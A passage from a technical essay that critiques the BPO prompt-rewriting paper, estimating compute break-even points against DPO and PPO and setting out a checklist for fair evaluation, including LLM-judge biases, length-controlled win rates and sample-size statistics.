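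BPO saves compute when the main model is large or when one rewriter serves several models. DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model takes ten times as many operations as on a 7-billion-parameter one, while BPO's rewriter stays the same size. But the estimate leaves out the compute ChatGPT used on BPO's training data.

### When a prompt costs more than training

With enough requests, the extra text in a fixed prompt costs more than training would have.

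Take a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs with 500 tokens per answer, including the prompt. One pass of DPO processes 60 million tokens at 8 operations per parameter, or 480 million in total. A 1,000-token prefix, about as long as URIAL's prompt, adds 2,000 operations per parameter to each request. The prefix has therefore cost as much as DPO after

$$\frac{60{,}000{,}000 \times 8}{1{,}000 \times 2} = 240{,}000 \text{ requests.}$$

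The number of parameters cancels out, so the result is the same for any model size. PPO on the same number of sampled tokens, with a reward model trained on the same pairs, breaks even at 840,000 requests.

Most servers can reduce the compute needed for a fixed prefix with *prefix caching*, which processes the prefix once, saves the intermediate results and reuses them for later requests. The main overhead is then memory. For Llama-2-7B, the saved results take about half a megabyte per token, or 0.5 GB for 1,000 tokens, and all requests can share them. Some providers charge less for cached tokens. If they charge a tenth of the normal price, the break-even point moves to 2.4 million requests.

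A rewriter like BPO's benefits much less from caching because every user's message is different. Suppose it processes a 100-token message and generates a 150-token replacement. The main model then has 50 more tokens to process. The table compares this case with fixed prompts.

| Prompt method | Extra operations per parameter of the main model | Requests before it has cost as much as DPO |
|---|---|---|
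| 1,000-token prefix, no caching | 2,000 | 240,000 |
| 300-token system prompt, no caching | 600 | 800,000 |
| 7B rewriter and 7B main model | 600 | 800,000 |
| 7B rewriter and 70B main model | 150 | 3.2 million |
| 1,000-token prefix, cached at a tenth of the price | 200 | 2.4 million |

The rewriter's figures are too low. They leave out its training, and writing 150 tokens takes more GPU time than reading them. The user also has to wait for the new prompt before the main model can start. If the rewritten prompt leads to longer answers, as BPO's often seem to, each extra token adds compute. DPO can lengthen answers too, so a fair comparison would measure the length of both models' answers.

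Context distillation, which trains a prompt's effect into the weights, makes up for its initial compute after fewer requests. Suppose a team generates 20,000 answers of 500 tokens using the 1,000-token prefix, then trains the model on those answers with the prefix removed. Reading the prefix takes 40 million operations per parameter, writing the answers takes 20 million and SFT takes 60 million. The total of 120 million equals the compute needed to process the uncached prefix for 60,000 requests.

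For a small model, though, these costs are all modest. DPO on 60 million tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model would take between about 2 and 16 GPU-hours, depending on how efficiently the GPUs run. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price *Olmo 3* uses for an H100, this costs between $5 and $31. Collecting the preference pairs, searching for good settings and testing the results will usually cost far more. GPU compute matters more to the choice of method when the model is large, when the training is PPO, or when a prompt will be used for millions of requests.

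### Training models without access to their weights

Cheng and colleagues also argue, too broadly, that users can't train some closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI had opened GPT-3.5-turbo to supervised fine-tuning in August 2023, three months before their paper appeared. In December 2024 it added preference fine-tuning, which runs DPO on pairs that the customer uploads. In 2025 it opened a reasoning model, o4-mini, to reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a grader that scores the answers. Google has offered preference tuning for some Gemini models through its cloud service.

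With these services, the provider trains the model on its own GPUs and keeps the tuned weights on its servers. The customer pays per token or per hour and doesn't have to find 140 GB of GPU memory. Customers can adjust few settings and can't inspect the model during training as closely as they could with their own copy. They may also pay more per token to use the tuned model, which raises the cost of every request, as a prompt does.

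Providers choose which models to open for tuning and can withdraw them later, and their newest models often can't be tuned. For models that aren't open for tuning, Cheng and colleagues' argument still holds, and changing the prompt is the only option.

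## Testing fairly whether a method beats PPO and DPO

A fair test gives every method the same starting point, the same data and the same chance to do well. This takes care when one method trains the model and another rewrites the prompt, because they use different amounts of compute and may not even answer the same text. A team that wants a trustworthy result can follow these steps in order:

1. Start every method from the same model, normally the SFT model. Include that model in the results, since its score shows whether PPO and DPO improved anything.
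2. Give every method the same preference pairs, whether it uses them to train the model or to learn a prompt. If a stronger model helps one method, for example by writing training examples, say so and try to give the others similar help.
3. Set a tuning budget before the first run and publish it, such as nine settings per method. Pick the best setting on validation prompts, then train it with several random seeds.
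4. Use the same decoding settings for every model. *RainbowPO* (2024), for example, fixes the temperature, the range of tokens to sample from and the maximum length for all models on AlpacaEval. A second temperature shows whether the first one happened to suit one method.
5. Match the compute spent on each answer. In the earlier estimate, a 7-billion-parameter rewriter added as many operations to each request as generating 300 more tokens with a main model of the same size. The PPO and DPO models could spend that much on a second answer and let a reward model choose.
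6. Show the judge the user's original request, even if the model answered a rewritten one, and hide which method produced each answer.
7. Test on prompts that no method used for training or tuning, after removing near-copies of the training prompts.
8. Use more than one kind of measure. Human ratings, tasks with checkable answers and an LLM judge have different weaknesses, so agreement between them means more than agreement between two LLM judges.

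### Longer answers and how to correct for them

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its designers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because people in their data had also tended to prefer longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that a prompt can easily exploit this. They added one sentence to the prompt of the benchmark's baseline, a GPT-4 model, and compared the results with its ordinary answers. The model won 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

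A win rate of 64.3% is a win-rate difference of 28.6 points. This is larger than BPO's best result on a commercial model, 22.0 points with GPT-3.5-turbo, although the test prompts and judges differed.

Dubois and colleagues' correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\big(a + b\,\tanh(\Delta/s) + c\,d_x\big)$$

Here $a$ measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $b$ is the effect of length on the judge. The last term accounts for the difficulty $d_x$ of each instruction. Because tanh flattens out, an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. After fitting the regression, one sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions.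 The result is the *length-controlled win rate*, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose $a$ is 0, $b$ is 0.8, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the instruction term, the raw win rate is σ(0.8 × 0.76) = 65%. Without the length term, it is 50%, so the whole lead came from length.

With this correction, the GPT-4 model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two instructions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models with preference training. One Mistral model trained with DPO dropped from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

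The length correction may remove part of a real improvement if a longer answer wins because it contains a necessary warning. It also corrects only for length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% with a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every instruction, while the best verified model at the time scored 57.5%. Someone should therefore read a sample of the answers, even when the score is high.

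### Other faults of LLM judges

Judges can favour an answer because of where it appears. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which swapping the order of two answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. In its own tests of 21 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B favoured one position 69% of the time. Qwen also gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal the problem.

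Newer LLM judges are less affected by the order of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, told every judge to ignore the order. They then measured how often swapping the answers changed the verdict, beyond how often it changed when they sent the same prompt twice. This excess was 37% and 21% for two judges from 2024, but at most 6% for five from 2026. They also tested eight models that return a probability for each answer without writing any text. These cost far less than ordinary LLM judges, but all eight had a position bias.

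Random ordering, which Cheng and colleagues used, stops this bias from consistently favouring one method but leaves individual verdicts unreliable. Judging every pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie is better, though it doubles the number of judgements. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, combined this two-order approach with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Agreement with human labels rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance.

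Formatting affected LLM judges' choices more than position did in Soumik's tests. Four of five judges strongly preferred answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two human raters chose it 57% of the time on average. A prompt that asks for a well-organised answer could therefore raise scores more with an LLM judge than with human raters.

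Studies disagree on whether current judges still favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts for any of their 21 judges. Soumik compared answers with versions expanded to nearly three times their length. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which Norman and colleagues also tested, clearly preferred the longer versions, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. Soumik's test used only 50 pairs, but it isolates the effect of length better because correlations across ordinary answers don't separate length from quality. In their 2026 study, Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their judges penalised padding. A team should measure its own judge's bias rather than assume that longer answers have an advantage.

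Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to measure. A judge that fails a question may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and may pick its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's poor answer with an equally poor one from another model. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own worse answers an average 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' equally poor answers. About half the results they re-examined from earlier studies remained statistically significant.

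Self-preference also appears when judges score answers against a rubric. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), this bias grew with answer length on a health benchmark and a coding benchmark. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence for this. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that just labelling an answer as the judge's own or another model's can also bias the verdict.

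This bias can affect a test of DPO through the training data. GPT-4 wrote the chosen answer in about a third of BPO's preference pairs. If the DPO models trained on the same pairs, they learned to write more like GPT-4, which was also one of the two judges. DPO's gain over the original 7B model was nearly twice as large when GPT-4 judged as when Claude did, while the two judges' results for BPO's gain were closer. Self-preference would explain this pattern, but so might the judging setup, because Claude had different instructions and could not declare a tie.

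Even a judge's agreement with people needs careful reading, because two raters sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement on human comparisons from MT-Bench corresponded to a κ of about 0.48. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70. The κ of 0.48 may be lower partly because it includes ties, which the 85% figure excludes.

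### How many prompts a comparison needs

Every test set is a sample, and another sample of prompts would give a somewhat different result. To estimate how different, score each prompt +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If $w$ and $l$ are the shares of wins and losses among $n$ prompts, the standard error of the win-rate difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w - l)^2}{n}}.$$

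For BPO against DPO on Vicuna-7B, with GPT-4 as judge, this gives:

| Test set | Prompts | BPO wins | DPO wins | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Eval | 80 | 53.8% | 42.5% | +11.3 | 10.9 |
| Self-Instruct Eval | 252 | 40.1% | 51.6% | −11.5 | 6.0 |
| Dolly Eval | 200 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| BPO-test | 200 | 45.0% | 44.0% | +1.0 | 6.7 |
| Average | 732 | | | +0.2 | 3.9 |

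The standard error of the average is the square root of the sum of the four squared standard errors, divided by four. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, here from −7.5 to +7.9 points. BPO's lead of 0.2 points is therefore compatible with a clear win for either method. The 80 prompts of Vicuna Eval account for almost half the variance.

PPO's gain of 7.0 points over the original 7B model is of borderline statistical significance. Its standard error is 3.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to +14.4. With Claude as judge, the gain is 3.8 points, slightly less than one standard error. Using both judges does not double the sample, because both evaluate answers to the same prompts.

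To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(w + l - d^2)}{d^2}$$

prompts. If 10% of comparisons are ties, a 5-point difference needs about 2,800 prompts. A 10-point difference needs about 700, and a 1-point difference about 71,000. With a standard error of 3.9, Cheng and colleagues' test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true 5-point difference.

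A test needs more prompts when the judge makes mistakes. If a judge picks the wrong winner at random in 20% of cases, a true 5-point difference is measured as 3 points, and the test needs about 7,800 prompts. Adding prompts reduces the effect of random mistakes but can't remove a judge's bias, such as a preference for lists.

The standard error also leaves out variation between training runs. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 2 points across random seeds, comparing one run of each adds an error of 2.8 points. The total error in the example above would then be 4.8 points instead of 3.9.

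### Signs of a weak baseline

Readers can't easily spot a weak baseline because its final score doesn't show how much better the same algorithm could have done. Suppose a method's score varies across reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of nine settings will then score about 3 points higher, on average, than one chosen at random. A researcher who tries nine settings for the new method and only one for PPO gives the new method this advantage without being dishonest. The advantage is about four times PPO's average lead over DPO in Ivison and colleagues' comparison.

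Some signs are visible in a paper or its appendix:

- There is only one run of each baseline, with the software's default settings.
- The learning rate, batch size or β is missing.
- There are no learning curves showing reward, KL divergence and answer length during training.
- PPO or DPO scores below the SFT model.
- PPO trails DPO by a wide margin on chat tasks, although careful comparisons found them close.
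- The baseline scores come from another paper, which may have used a different judge or different prompts.

None of these proves that a baseline is weak, and a weak baseline can still match or beat SFT. In Xu and colleagues' tests, PPO with poor settings failed on code but did well on dialogue, so a check on one task doesn't guarantee a good baseline on another. A team can first run its PPO and DPO code on a public task with known results. If the code can't reproduce those results, beating it is little evidence that a new method is better.

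### Extra checks for prompt methods

A prompt rewriter can win comparisons by changing what the user asked for. To measure how often this happens, raters can compare the original and rewritten prompts side by side and judge whether a good answer to the rewritten prompt would fully satisfy the original. The sample needs to be reasonably large, because even if 100 rewrites contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

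Lost constraints are easier to check automatically. The evaluation should include requests with a word limit, a fixed number of items or a required format, and test the answers against the original request.

Evaluators should report the average answer length for every method and add a control that puts one fixed sentence asking for detail before each request. The prompt rewriter is useful to the extent that it beats this control. Evaluators should also test the PPO and DPO models with the sentence, since a team that deploys them could use it too.

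A fair test reports results for mathematics and long inputs separately, because an average can hide failures. Cheng and colleagues report an average improvement in win rate of over 10% on closed tasks such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, even though their rewriter is weak on maths prompts. Vicuna Eval has 80 questions in eight categories, or about ten per category, so the standard error for each category is around 30 points, far too large to show whether the rewriter helps. The test should also check that long passages reach the main model unchanged and that, on questions with a right answer, the rewriter has not put the solution into the prompt.

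### The checklist applied to one claim

The table applies the checks to Cheng and colleagues' claim that BPO outperforms PPO and DPO, using GPT-4's verdicts for the sampling error.

| Check | What the paper reports | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting model | All methods use the same two Vicuna models, but BPO adds a rewriter trained from Llama-2-7b-chat | Partly |
| Same preference data | PPO's data come from BPO's four datasets; the appendix does not describe DPO's | Unclear |
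| Stated tuning budget | One epoch of PPO, as the software recommends; nothing for DPO | No |
| Same decoding | Default settings for every tested model | Yes |
| Matched compute per answer | BPO runs a second model on each request | No |
| Judge sees the original request | Not stated | Unclear |
| Held-out prompts | Three outside test sets and a held-out part of BPO's own data | Yes |
| More than one kind of measure | Two LLM judges; no human ratings or length correction | No |
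| Control for position | Random order, rather than both orders for each pair | Partly |
| Lead over PPO larger than sampling error | 13.8 points on 7B (3.6 standard errors) and 7.9 on 13B (2.0) | Yes on 7B, barely on 13B |
| Lead over DPO larger than sampling error | 0.2 points on 7B and 0.9 on 13B, both well under one standard error | No |
| Strong baselines | No β or batch size for PPO, and PPO's own gain on 7B is borderline | Doubtful |
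| User's intent and constraints kept | Examples include a lost source text and a short essay turned into a detailed one | No |
| Mathematics and long inputs | The team lists both as weaknesses | No |
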